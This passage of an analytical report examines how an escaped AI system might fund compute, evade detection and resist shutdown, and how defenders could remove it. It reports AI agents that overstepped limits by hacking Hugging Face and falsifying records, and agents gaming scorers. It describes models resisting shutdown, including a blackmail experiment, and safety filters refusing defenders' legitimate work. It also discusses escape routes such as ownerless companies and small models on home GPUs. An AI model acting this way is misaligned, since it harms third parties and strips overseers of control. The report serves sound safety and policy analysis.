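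In theory, an AI system could do without a sponsor by using a company that has no human owners. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow such a company. A person would set up a limited liability company whose founding agreement required it to follow the decisions of software, and would then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The company could still own property and sign contracts, including one for cloud computers.

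Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Many American states require a company to dissolve after 90 days without a member. The company would also need a bank account, and US banks must identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. The November chip rule adds a similar obstacle at any data centre that checks who owns its customers. A person would still have to set the company up, and anyone willing to do that could rent the GPU instead. The ownerless company would be more useful later, once the system had an income, as a way to keep running after its sponsor was gone.

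### The weakest barrier

The customer check is the weakest barrier, because it works only if no person helps the AI. For an agent acting alone, without a stolen account, the check is probably a bigger obstacle than the rent. But a person with a working card passes it easily, and a provider that has verified the person has no legal duty to ask whether anyone is in charge of the model. Better identity checks would do little to prevent this. To detect it, a provider would have to look at what its customers' machines are doing, which raises serious problems of privacy and cost.

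Lack of income is the stronger barrier in the long run. Sponsors lose interest and owners cancel stolen accounts, so a system that cannot earn money must keep finding new sponsors or accounts. The barrier is also much higher for larger models. Plenty of people could afford $1,800 a month to experiment with a small model, but very few would pay $28,800 for a large one, and a provider is more likely to question a new customer who asks for 16 linked GPUs. An escaped system that relied on other people's money would therefore probably start with a small model, which would have to be capable enough to avoid being caught.

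## Whether an escaped system could be found and shut down

How long an escaped system lasted would depend on who noticed it and what they could switch off. An agent that has broken out but not copied itself elsewhere still needs its operator's computers. A copy on a rented machine needs the company that rents it out. If copies are running on hundreds of hacked machines whose owners don't know they are there, no one company can remove them all.

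### Who can switch it off

An operator can end a break-out by stopping the model, but it first has to know that its own agents are responsible. OpenAI could have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face at any time, but it didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed the same half of the attacks in all ten runs, and they caught only eight attacks every time. Anthropic reported this result with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, so its current monitors may be better. Axios also describes a commercial "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which stops an agent and blocks the passwords and keys it needs. That would work well on an agent that has only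 the keys its operator gave it, but OpenAI's July agents had stolen many others.

A cloud company can stop a copy of an AI system running on its machines whether or not the copy resists, because the company controls the physical computer underneath the virtual machine. Within minutes, it can suspend the account and keep the disk as evidence. Finding the right account takes longer. An unpaid bill, a stolen card or a complaint from a hacking victim would draw attention to the account, but a system that paid on time and prompted no complaints would give the company little reason to look. After a tip-off, a provider might hesitate to cut off a paying customer who seemed to have broken no law, but cloud contracts generally allow it to suspend accounts that it considers a security risk, and few companies would want a reputation for sheltering escaped AI systems.

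Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine a harder case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gives the developer no control over it or its hardware. If the data centre's operator won't act, the government has to go to court, which takes time.

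Cutting the electricity would not be a quick alternative. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it fast enough, and point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Their analysis covers only systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

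### How Hugging Face removed the July agents

The July attack is the best evidence of how a real defence against AI agents works, although the models stayed at OpenAI throughout. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion using a language model that separates real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts. Several signals that fitted together exposed the break-in.

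The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacking agents had done. They built a timeline, listed the stolen passwords and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried leading models through their developers' APIs, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company. It now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

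A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models to decipher most of them. Much of the evidence came from logs on the hijacked application at Modal, which Hugging Face retrieved while fighting off the intrusion. An agent trying to hide would have had good reason to delete those logs.

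To shut the agents out, Hugging Face fixed the two flaws in its dataset-processing software that had let them in. It rebuilt the servers they had taken over, cancelled the passwords and keys they had touched, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which programs its clusters would run.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Much of that time fell on a weekend, and one of Hugging Face's repairs was to make sure that serious alarms reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Removing the agents seems to have been quick, but Hugging Face owned or controlled the systems it had to clean, and the agents' main coordinators had already stopped. Hugging Face also didn't know where the attack came from, and its announcement on 16 July said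 that it didn't know which model was involved, or even whether that model was open or closed. If the models had been running on rented or hacked machines, shutting them out of Hugging Face's systems would not have stopped them from attacking someone else's.

### What it took to remove ordinary botnets

Security companies and police have years of experience with malicious programs that spread across machines belonging to many different owners. Two of the best-known cases, Conficker and Emotet, ended quite differently.

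Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, and it infected millions of computers. Each infected machine generated a daily list of web addresses, 250 in early versions, and checked them for instructions, so Conficker's makers needed to register only one address to regain control. In early 2009 Microsoft, security firms, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses first. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 national and other domains, and the group had to get registries around the world to cooperate.

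The group largely kept the makers from using their network, but it couldn't clean the infected machines. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected computers, although the makers had abandoned them. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but the researchers saw no effect from them.

Emotet had central servers, which made it easier to attack. It spread mainly through email, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. Police in eight countries spent about two years preparing, then took control of several hundred servers in January 2021. They redirected the infected machines to their own servers and sent out a timed update that removed Emotet on 25 April without the owners doing anything. Emotet was back by November. Some of the people behind it were still free, and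 another botnet, TrickBot, installed the new version for them.

The Conficker worm kept running after its makers lost control of it, but it did little harm without instructions. Police removed the Emotet malware, but people who could rebuild it remained. An escaped AI system would combine the two problems, because any working copy that survived could itself rebuild the system.

### How an AI system would differ

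An escaped system could also adapt faster than Conficker, whose makers took weeks to respond to the working group with a new version. The Toronto worm rewrote parts of its own code during a seven-day run, though nobody was trying to stop it. A copy that lost contact with the others could look for a new way to reach them or carry on alone. The July agents showed some of this resourcefulness. According to IST, they improvised a channel for instructions out of public text-sharing and file-drop sites, which let them keep track of their work from one short session to the next.

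An AI system would be harder to hide on someone's computer than the Conficker worm was, because it is far larger and uses more power. Conficker took up less than a megabyte and used almost no processing power, so it could run for years without the owner noticing. The smallest model that Air and colleagues used successfully takes up about 27 gigabytes of GPU memory and keeps the GPU busy while it runs. A powerful graphics card drawing 400 watts around the clock uses nearly 10 kilowatt-hours a day, about a third of what an average American household uses. The owner might notice the noise, the heat or a slow computer before seeing the electricity bill. The system could limit itself to running while the owner was asleep, but it would then get less done.

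An escaped system could ease this problem by copying the Toronto worm's design, in which many ordinary machines send requests to a few that have GPUs, but this would give defenders better targets. Traffic from thousands of infected computers would lead defenders to the GPU machines, much as it led police to Emotet's servers, and removing those machines would leave the rest without access to the model.

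Defenders who captured a working copy could run it in a laboratory, put it in the same situation hundreds of times and see what it tended to do, which they can't do with a human criminal. Anthropic used this method to replay its own incidents. Other copies with the same weights would probably make many of the same mistakes, unless they had trained themselves further.

### Exercises and plans

No government or cloud company appears to have published a detailed plan for removing an escaped AI system. Most of the public preparation consists of exercises and studies.

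The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington in April 2025. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments responding to ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The institute ran a second exercise that June and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adds that the two exercises exposed a gap in knowledge between policymakers and AI researchers. It proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, where 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. The institute rated the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2.

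*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme scenario, which RAND, an American research institute, ran four times. Participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Their advice depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting alone, and the responses they favoured in each case were incompatible. The July attack suggests that identifying the attacker could be difficult in practice, since Hugging Face learned the source only when OpenAI got in touch. Many participants also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread very widely. The exercise is evidence of how officials might react to such a situation, but not of how likely it is to arise.

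RAND also studied what the US could do by itself, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three measures:

- **Nuclear explosions in space.** Their electromagnetic pulses can destroy electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland US with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside. Other nuclear powers might also take the explosions for an attack.
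- **Shutting down the internet.** The US might be able to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run most of its central servers. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the whole internet quickly would be impossible.
- **Releasing other AI programs.** Some would compete with the rogue system for computing power, and others would hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer thinks these more likely to work than the other two, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter free enough to beat the rogue system might itself be hard to control.

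Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that shutting down the internet would at best contain the system without removing it. This is a good reason not to count on a last-minute rescue, but it is much less informative about an ordinary escape. Vermeer deliberately left out the local measures people would try first, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network.

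In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from removing the threat. The threat has to be removed before anyone lifts the restrictions, because dormant copies could otherwise restart the incident. For accidents in which no system is working against people, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that resists, he recommends that officials authorise and escalate the response in stages planned in advance, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies.

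Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. AI companies have their own contingency plans, but some are not about stopping an AI system. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that the companies were preparing for the public's reaction to a disaster. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes is more useful, but it applies to agents on OpenAI's own systems.

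### The case that nobody could remove it

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once agents can copy themselves, obtain computers and evade shutdown, nobody has the authority to stop them all, because each owner can clean only their own machines. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that even a cooperative company may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, since training alone spreads many copies across many chips. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one cheap hard drive. A system might also keep running in a country that refused to help shut it down, a possibility that *Can we just pull the plug?* raises too.

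The lack of a single authority doesn't necessarily prevent a shutdown. Nobody had authority over all of Emotet's victims, yet the police still reached most of them. But that operation took years to prepare, and the criminals didn't know it was coming. An AI system could make many copies of itself in that time.

Barnett's point about deletion is correct but matters less than it seems to, because a weights file does nothing while it sits on a disk. If the system uses an open-weight model, thousands of harmless copies of that file already exist, and deleting them all would be impossible and pointless. Defenders would have to find the machines running the model and the small programs that could start it again. Those programs are as easy to hide as ordinary malware, so it would be hard to prove that the system was completely gone. Keeping the number of running copies low is a more realistic aim,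 and it would be enough for most purposes.

### The case that GPUs would give it away

The opposing argument is that a system that needs scarce hardware cannot spread very far. Barnett's own paper supports this. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, whose owners know what they have and can switch it off. Outside them, an escaped system would have to use whatever GPUs it could find, and each one it took over would be an expensive machine that its owner was probably using.

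The population would grow only if the average copy produced more than one successor before somebody removed it. The later copies in Air and colleagues' tests would have needed 8 to 16 hours to produce another, far less than the ten days that companies typically take to notice an intruder. A copy that lasted ten days and reproduced every 16 hours would produce 15 successors, and the population would grow rapidly. But the researchers gave each copy the address of a vulnerable GPU server. If finding one took two weeks, the average copy would produce fewer than one successor, and the population would die out.

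Nobody has measured how long that search would take. It would probably get longer as an outbreak went on, because the system would take over the easiest machines first and their owners would fix the flaws. Defenders can also shorten the ten days. Hugging Face took two and a half days, and constant load on a GPU is easier to notice than an intruder quietly copying documents.

### Why the answer depends on model size

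Both arguments can be right, because they assume different models. Storing each parameter in half a byte gives a rough idea of where each size could run:

| Model size | Compressed weights | A machine that could run it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | A gaming PC with a 24 GB graphics card | Its owner, often someone at home |
| 122 billion parameters | 61 GB | A server with one 80 GB GPU | A cloud company, business or university |
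| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB GPUs | A data centre or large institution |

These boundaries are approximate, because some desktop computers have enough shared memory to run the middle model slowly, and software can split a large model across several smaller machines. But a split model would have to pass data between the machines for each word it produced, so it would be slow and would stall whenever one of them dropped out.

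If an escaped system needs a trillion-parameter model to survive, defenders could probably find it and shut it down. An eight-GPU server draws around 10 kilowatts at full load and costs as much as a house, so there are not many outside places with professional staff. A few hundred hidden copies would be a serious crime problem, but investigators could work through them one by one. If a 27-billion-parameter model is enough, the hosts could include millions of home computers whose owners have no security team and don't know what their graphics cards are doing. Many of those machines would never be cleaned, as happened with the Conficker worm, but here the copy on each one could still act.

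Air and colleagues expect the required hardware to become cheaper with each generation of models, and warn that containment will then be much harder. Their results with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest the same, but nobody was trying to find the model and shut it down. An escaped model would have to find its own targets, keep itself funded and evade professionals who have far stronger models. That is much harder, and there is no good evidence that a model of that size can do it today.

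Barnett proposes building location tracking into new AI chips and giving small buyers cloud access to chips instead of selling them the hardware. Both measures would make large models easier to find, but they wouldn't affect the graphics cards that people already have at home.

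## Whether a goal is enough without self-awareness

Identity checks, rent and the risk of removal matter only if an agent tries to escape. Researchers who worry about escape mostly have in mind an agent that tries because its sandbox keeps it from finishing a task, rather than one that has become self-aware and wants to be free, as machines in films usually have.

### Consciousness, awareness and goals

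People often confuse consciousness, self-awareness and situational awareness. Consciousness means having experiences, and there is no accepted test for it in a language model. Self-awareness means recognising oneself as a distinct individual and being able to think about one's own states. Situational awareness is a model's usable knowledge of what it is, where it runs and whether someone is testing it. A model can have that knowledge without experiencing anything, just as a car's navigation system can store the car's position.

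A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards, changing its methods when something blocks the way. A chess program has a goal in this sense, because if you defend against one attack, it looks for another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI agents to chess programs when he discussed the summer's hacking incidents with Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. He said an agent is "just a program pursuing its objectives".

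Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that agents can go rogue for various reasons, but that sentience is not one of them. For example, he said that training teaches models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect of them, such as not hacking. His colleague Vincent Conitzer thinks researchers need to do more work comparing AI and human cognition. Sap's point doesn't depend on the results, because a conscious agent and an unconscious one with the same goal and abilities could take the same steps.

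Much of the writing on escape describes what an AI "wants" or "fears". The legal scholar Peter Salib uses such words too in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), but adds that readers can take them as metaphors. A capable system that pursues an objective will act as if it had those mental states. That is enough to predict what it will do, but not to decide how people ought to treat it.

### Why access and survival serve almost any goal

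Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He wrote that many different agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The instrumental goals that matter most for escape are access, money, computing power and staying switched on.

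Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch the coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so the task alone gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) breaks the argument into three steps: staying on would help an agent achieve many possible goals, so agents with those goals are likely to try to stay on, which makes them likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks the move from the first step to the second needs more support than it usually gets, because an agent can have several goals at once. If an agent sent to fetch coffee also cares about doing what people ask, resisting shutdown would help it get the coffee but work against its other goals.

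### When crossing a limit pays

A small calculation makes the role of the goal clearer. Suppose an agent gets one point for finishing a task. If it stays within its limits, it succeeds with probability *p*. If it crosses them, it succeeds with probability *q*, but there is a probability *d* that somebody detects the crossing, which costs the agent *c* points. Staying inside is worth *p* on average and crossing is worth *q* − *dc*, so an agent that does whatever scores best will cross when

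*q* − *dc* > *p*

If a task is impossible within the limits, *p* = 0. With *q* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, a penalty of one point makes crossing worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the agent crosses. A penalty of five points makes crossing worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the agent stays inside. The break-even penalty is three points. If the task were easier, with *p* = 0.5, the agent would stay inside even without a penalty.

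No term in the inequality refers to a self. The agent needs some estimate of what works and what its downsides are, and a program without self-awareness could make the comparison.

A penalty deters an agent only if training has taught the agent to take it into account, so a lawsuit against its operator is not part of *c* unless training made it so. The penalty also has to leave the agent worse off than an honest failure would. Disqualification doesn't deter an agent with an impossible task, because the agent would score zero whether it cheated and got caught or failed honestly.

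Rewarding the agent for stopping has a similar effect. If it earns 0.25 points for reporting that a task is broken, crossing at a one-point penalty is no longer its best choice, because crossing is worth only 0.2 points. OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping safely follows roughly this logic. The effect also fits Anthropic's finding that a model gave up every time once it was told it could abandon a broken task without penalty.

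Real agents rarely do this calculation explicitly. Training strengthens habits that scored well, and the inequality roughly predicts which habits those will be. But one of the July agents, 49903, did reason this way about tampering with the scoring process. It had already cheated in another way, which made it more than 90% sure that it had the right flag. It estimated that tampering had a less than 5% chance of helping and a more than 20% chance of ruining its submission, so it dropped the idea.

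### What the July agents wrote

The July attack is a good test of this account because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. Written reasoning can leave out or misstate what drove a model's choice, but these agents were unusually open about cheating in theirs.

The agents usually started with an impossible task. The agent that set up the main message board had to get a flag out of a program through one specified flaw. It worked out that the program threw away the output of the faulty step, so the flaw could never reveal anything. Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

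Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several motives:

| What the agents appeared to want | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
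| Whatever they might find by exploring | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The ranking is more believable because it agrees with what the agents did. It also gives the instrumental argument some direct support, since about two-thirds of the agents appeared to seek passwords or infrastructure for their general usefulness, while staying switched on is not on the list.

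The scorer mattered so much because the agents were mistaken about it. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't check this. The agents could have submitted their flags for full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. In the inequality, *p* and *q* therefore have to stand for what the agent believes, since a false belief about its test can lead it to do real damage that benefits no one.

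It is harder to explain by a goal alone why agents helped each other. Some ended or endangered their own runs to collect information that only other agents could use. One accepted an experiment on the condition of "permadeath", meaning that it would almost certainly lose its chance of finishing its task. Another had a very large budget left and hesitated, but its peers urged it on and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Both believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and the agents may have carried this habit over to agents they didn't know.

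These episodes count against the idea that the agents were trying to survive. An agent protecting its own existence would not have volunteered.

The agents also knew that they were exceeding their authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on "target server, not HF infra". Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people), and the first agent obeyed. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did so.

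These agents had situational awareness as well as a goal. They knew how much of their budgets remained, that other copies were running in parallel, and that their runs would end when they submitted an answer. The attack relied on this knowledge. Their awareness was patchy, however. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but ignored the record of their reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. Nothing they did required a further sense of self.

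### Four patterns from training

OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The first three correspond to parts of the inequality.

The agents had learned in training that crossing limits was rewarded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test, reached the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools had no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and was also rewarded. In both cases, *c* was zero in training because the grader checked only the finished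 work.

The agents were persistent, so they kept looking for a better *q*. OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the message board on harder tasks and when they had more room to reason. Communication then raised *q* further, because each agent could use what the others had found.

The inequality assumes a fixed task, so it doesn't cover goals that agents adopt while running. One agent observed that its task had been a hacking exercise and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". So an operator who knows what task it assigned may not know what its agents are now trying to do.

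OpenAI calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. An attack by hundreds of agents may well need all three, but a single agent can overstep its limits with much less.

### The gym booking

In August an Australian known as Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant used OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to websites, email and other services, and according to Willison (2026) the model was Claude Opus 4.6. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the assistant got around the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the assistant tried removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew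 from fourth to third. When he asked the assistant to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't.

In this case, a person wanted something, the usual way of getting it was slow, and the assistant found another. There was no scorer, message board or long struggle with an impossible task. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that it was a "textbook alignment failure". ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, said the assistant had completed the task in an unintended way that the user hadn't explicitly approved. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes the same pattern here as in the July attack, with people setting the objective and agents improvising the means.

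Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious of his story. Even if the story is accurate, the barrier was very weak, and Shafiabady attributed much of the risk to fragile software. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse to do such things. The case is evidence that a mundane goal can lead an agent to break a rule, but weaker evidence that such a goal could lead one to get past a serious defence.

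### Experiments with shutdown

If staying on is a useful instrumental goal, agents should sometimes resist being switched off, and in tests they have. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The emails gave the model both a reason to resist and a way to do it, so the result shows what a model can do in a contrived situation but is little evidence of how often such situations would arise.

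Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a plainer experiment in 2026, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

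When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they told it that shutdown took priority over the current task, but fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a different explanation in 2025, suspecting that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep asking for the next task, the models stopped resisting. The models also didn't resist when the researchers explained that the shutdown would wipe the model so that a more capable system could replace it. If the models had valued their own survival, that explanation should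 have made them resist more.

This is strong evidence against a survival instinct in those models, which are all more than a year old, but weaker evidence against the instrumental argument. A model that sidesteps a shutdown because it thinks its user wants the remaining problems solved behaves much like Russell's coffee robot. The disagreement is about how easily an operator can fix the behaviour. A clearer instruction was enough to fix it in the maths problems. The July agents also had a clear instruction, to use only the specified flaw, but they spent days looking for ways around it.

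### The mathematics of power-seeking

Several researchers have tried to prove that staying on helps achieve most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a simple mathematical model of decision-making, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others available. If somebody ranks the four outcomes at random, the favourite will be one of those three 75% of the time. In those cases staying on is the best choice, even though nobody has built in a wish to survive.

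Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this to trained agents in 2023. During training, an agent learns which actions score well in the situations it meets, but many goals would fit those scores and lead to different actions in new situations. If one of these goals would lead the agent to choose shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of some state the agent could keep returning to gives another goal that fits the training equally well. With that second goal, the agent would choose to stay on, provided that it cares enough about the future. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, the chance that the agent chooses shutdown is therefore at most one in two. With nine such states, it is at most one in ten.

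Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Modern models also apply what they have learned to new situations, so an agent that has learned to obey ordinary requests to stop will probably obey unfamiliar ones.

That is a good objection to the theorem, but models don't always carry over the lesson their developers intended. OpenAI believes that its agents' secret messaging grew out of training in permitted teamwork. The agents did generalise from that training, but they learned that collaborating is useful without learning to do it only where it is allowed.

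The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the instrumental argument more directly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) by asking what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open. He did not find a general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or gathering resources. He concluded that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic.

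The 75% example counts being switched off as a single outcome, which is why Gallow's results can seem inconsistent with it. Many things could happen in the world after a shutdown, and an agent that cares about the world could prefer some of them. If the example counted those outcomes separately, staying on would lose its advantage.

However, companies train agents mostly to do work that people want done, rather than to pursue random goals. Nearly all of this work needs a running computer, and often a password or an internet connection, so access should be a more common instrumental goal for real agents than for Gallow's. But most of this work also comes to an end, and surviving past that point doesn't help an agent complete its task.

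### Why an AI might not want a better successor

Salib accepts the instrumental argument but argues that a more capable AI would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons it would threaten people. This is his reply to people who fear escape, who often assume that an escaped system would improve itself until nobody could control it. He imagines a system that makes paper clips and builds a stronger one to collect steel for it. The new system starts taking apart the hardware that the old one runs on, and defends itself when the old one tries to switch it off.

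Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the paper-clip system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule will compete with it for metal. To avoid this, the two would have to share a goal that counts both systems' clips together. Salib therefore expects that AI systems of roughly human ability, if given the choice, would put off improving themselves until they knew how to align their successors.

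The argument applies to copying as well as self-improvement, because an exact copy with its own separate score would also be a rival. An agent concerned only with its own score would have little reason to set up copies elsewhere unless they worked to raise that score.

The July agents did not behave like this. When the agent that started the message board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it handed over its notes so the newcomer could continue the research. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, and the pause Salib predicted has not come. This may be because his argument requires models to think about the risk to themselves, and present models don't. Salib describes an agent with far more concern for its own future than any of the July agents showed. If he is right about such agents, greater self-awareness could make one form of runaway AI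 less likely.

### Agents that refused, and the hundredfold drop

Some agents found the message board, saw what was going on and left. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Such refusals were rare. But nearly all the agents ran on one model, so agents with the same weights and the same kind of task could make opposite choices. Having a goal and an opportunity did not determine what an agent did. Whether it acted on its scruples may have depended on small differences in what it had read, or on randomness in how the model picks its words.

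The instructions and software around a model seem to matter much more, judging by the hundredfold drop in attacks that OpenAI found with its standard customer set-up. OpenAI calls those experiments preliminary and says only that attacks "can drop" by that much, not that they do on average.

Even so, this is the best evidence against the view that break-outs follow naturally from having a goal. The same weights can be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another, and a page of text can raise *c* in the inequality. A hundredfold drop would turn 700 attackers into seven, who might never have found each other or built a message board. But with tens of thousands of agents running, seven attackers might still be enough for one to escape alone.

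The finding is less reassuring about a full escape, because those instructions are part of the operator's software, not the weights. An agent that installed a copy elsewhere could give it any instructions it chose.

### From a break-out to a full escape

A goal can cause a break-out, as the July agents showed, but a full escape also requires the agent to know that it runs on a file of weights and where that file is, or to know of another model it could install. This is factual knowledge, like knowing the address of a server. It is easy to find for an open-weight model, and some of the agents in Air and colleagues' experiment worked out for themselves where to download Qwen. The location of a guarded model's weights is a company secret, and the July agents apparently never looked for it.

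The agent also needs a reason to keep running after its task ends. Suppose that moving to another computer after breaking out would raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.35 and its chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5. If success is worth one point and detection subtracts one, breaking out alone has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while a full escape has an expected value of 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15. The agent would therefore break out but not move to another computer.

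The calculation is different for open-ended work. If a user tells an agent to keep a website online, or to earn as much as it can, every extra month of running has some value. Suppose the operator is about to end the run, and the months after it would be worth one more point. Escaping is then worth 0.85, ignoring the chance that detection would cut those months short. People already give agents standing jobs of this kind, so an ordinary instruction could give an agent a reason to keep running even if it has no attachment to life.

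Some researchers are trying to remove that reason. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in simple coin-collecting games. In one game, an agent can stop after two steps or press a button that gives it three more. It chooses each about equally often, even though the longer game offers more coins. Thorstad objects that giving up those coins is a real loss, and that the loss grows with what the agent could have achieved in the extra time. This loss may be acceptable for agents whose tasks are supposed to end.

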